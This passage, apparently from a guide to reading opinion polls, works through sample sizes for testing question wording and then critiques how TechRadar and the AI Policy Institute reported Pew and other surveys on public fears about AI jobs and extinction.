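The two versions of question 1 test whether people think of jobs more readily when the stem mentions daily life than when it mentions society. Pew's results from 2021 and 2025 suggested that they might, but those surveys differed in too many other ways to be sure. Here each respondent gets one of the two stems at random, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the wording.

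With the usual settings, the formula in *Sample Size for Comparing Two Groups* gives the number of people needed for each version as

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}}{p_1-p_2}\right)^2$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares the pollster expects in the two groups and *p̄* is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 set how much risk of error the pollster accepts. Select Statistics, a consultancy, gives 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, which means a one-in-twenty risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist. For 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, it gives 0.84.

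With shares of 40% and 50%, the calculation is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55} + 0.84\sqrt{0.24+0.25}\right)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 387$$

or about 390 people per version. A table from a Cambridge research unit, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, has 389 for the same case. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, because the difference is squared in the formula.

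Weighting raises it again. YouGov's weights in August 2025 had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.851, which gives a design effect of about 1 + 0.851², or 1.72. The last column applies that figure:

| Shares in the two versions | Difference | People per version | With weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 10 points | 390 | 670 |
| 45% and 50% | 5 points | 1,560 | 2,700 |
| 9% and 19% | 10 points | 190 | 320 |
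| 10% and 15% | 5 points | 685 | 1,180 |
| 1% and 3% | 2 points | 770 | 1,320 |

The first two rows are the cautious choice because shares near half require the largest samples. The third row uses the shares of respondents who named job loss in Pew's two surveys. If the stem made that much difference, an ordinary poll of 1,000 people would very probably detect it. The last row shows why the same test is of little use for extinction. If only 1% of people mention it under one stem, a poll of 1,000 could easily miss a tripling to 3% under the other.

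A pollster who only wants to know whether the wording matters can compare unweighted answers and use the smaller numbers. The comparison also works in an opt-in panel, because the computer assigns the stems at random even though people volunteered. The result shows that the stem changed these volunteers' answers, but applying it to everyone else requires assuming that the stem would affect them in much the same way.

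A test with 80% power will miss one real difference in five, so "no significant difference" in a small poll is weak evidence that the question stem doesn't matter.

### Six checks on a published result

Most people who read a poll didn't help design it, but they can often find the questionnaire. AAPOR's *A Journalist's Guide to Understanding Polls & Surveys* covers the first five of these checks. The sixth applies the distinction between the six quantities.

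1. What exactly did the question ask? In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew they favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% did.
2. Who answered it? The base may be voters, workers or only those who gave a certain answer earlier.
3. Which answers could people choose? Look for missing threats, a missing "not sure" and scales with more options on one side than the other.
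4. Which questions or arguments came before it?
5. Who paid for the poll, and what would they have liked it to find?
6. Which of the six did it measure: salience, endorsement, perceived likelihood, worry, priority under choice or personal stake?

A result can pass most of these checks and still not support the sentence written about it.

### Whether job replacement is "the biggest fear"

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* called job replacement the "biggest fear for most people", citing Pew's June survey. The results were based on all US adults, respondents could answer "not sure", and Pew doesn't campaign on AI, but the wording is a problem.

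Pew published two questions from that survey. One asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The other asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference over 20 years. Neither asked what people were afraid of, and the only threat either mentioned was fewer jobs. Pew did not rank fears in anything it published from the survey. It held back some other questions, including at least one between these two, so readers can't check what people read just before the jobs question.

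The 71% figure is the share of people who expect fewer jobs, so it measures perceived likelihood. Most of them probably dislike the prospect, but Pew didn't ask, and a few may welcome working less. McClain and Park blurred the distinction between expectation and worry before TechRadar did. They wrote in Pew's own article that "Worry over job loss, too, is on the rise", although the rising figure was the expectation. They didn't call job loss the biggest worry, however. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) accurately reported the same result as what people "expect".

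The published totals for the two questions also don't show whether jobs were the reason for people's concern. Pew found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. With 71% expecting fewer jobs, at least 23% of adults must have given both answers. But up to 29% could have been more concerned than excited without expecting fewer jobs, which would be more than half of the concerned group. The real overlap is surely larger than the minimum, but the totals don't show how much larger.

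TechRadar also reports that 63% of under-30s feared fewer jobs in 2024, but Pew's figure is 61%. In the same table, 63% is the 2026 result for people aged 65 and over, so the writer may have copied the wrong number.

Job loss is the biggest fear for most people only if more than half put it above every other threat. In March 2023, Public First gave Americans seven potential risks from advanced AI, and they considered rising unemployment the most important (AI Impacts). That result supports a claim about those seven risks only. Pew's survey supports a different claim, that 71% of US adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The question was the same both times, and the rise is well beyond Pew's 1.8-point margin of error for 2026.

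### Whether concern was "overwhelming"

The AI Policy Institute's 2023 release announced "Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI". Three of its most striking figures were the 70% who agreed with the extinction statement and two totals, 76% and 86%, that included people who answered "somewhat". Both totals came from scales with more options on one side than the other, which AAPOR's guidance on wording warns against. The share of voters who were "extremely" or "very" concerned about a threat to the existence of the human race was 43%.

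The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported that 76% "expressed worry" about such a threat. That wording is closer to the question than the institute's "believe".

A simpler result in the same release is the best support for the headline. When asked their main feeling about AI, 62% of voters said they were concerned, 21% excited and 16% neutral. Pew asked adults a similar question about two weeks later and found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited, and 36% felt both equally. Pew's concerned share is lower because more people chose the middle option. Among those who took a side, 84% were concerned in Pew's survey and 75% in the institute's. Although the institute is an advocate, its poll does not appear to have exaggerated general concern on this question.

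The release is a poorer guide to which risks concerned people. When the institute asked voters about seven possible risks, they were most concerned about AI being used to hack their personal data, at 81% (AI Impacts). The release omits this result, but says that public discussion had focused on jobs and that the institute would concentrate instead on preventing catastrophe and extinction. A reader could easily conclude that voters were most concerned about extinction.

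The institute also described its core mission as "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI. AAPOR says surveys shouldn't be used to produce predetermined results. The mission statement doesn't show that the institute rigged its survey, and the institute hired an outside pollster and linked to the full results. But a sponsor with that goal has a reason to choose the figures that best support it, so the questions missing from the press release are worth checking.

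The release has two smaller issues. It switches from "voters" to "Americans", though the poll covered only voters. It also gives a margin of error of 3.3 points, but AAPOR's guide for journalists advises against reporting one for a sample that wasn't chosen at random. Many pollsters with opt-in panels report one anyway.

AAPOR advises comparing a poll with others on the same subject. In September 2023, AI Impacts reviewed about 28 US surveys from that year and concluded that concern about AI was high. It also found that people considered AI less important than nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and that fewer than 1% named it the most important political issue.

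A fair headline for the institute's poll would have been that three times as many voters were concerned about AI as excited about it. A second sentence could have added that 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The release doesn't show that voters worried more about extinction than about losing their jobs.
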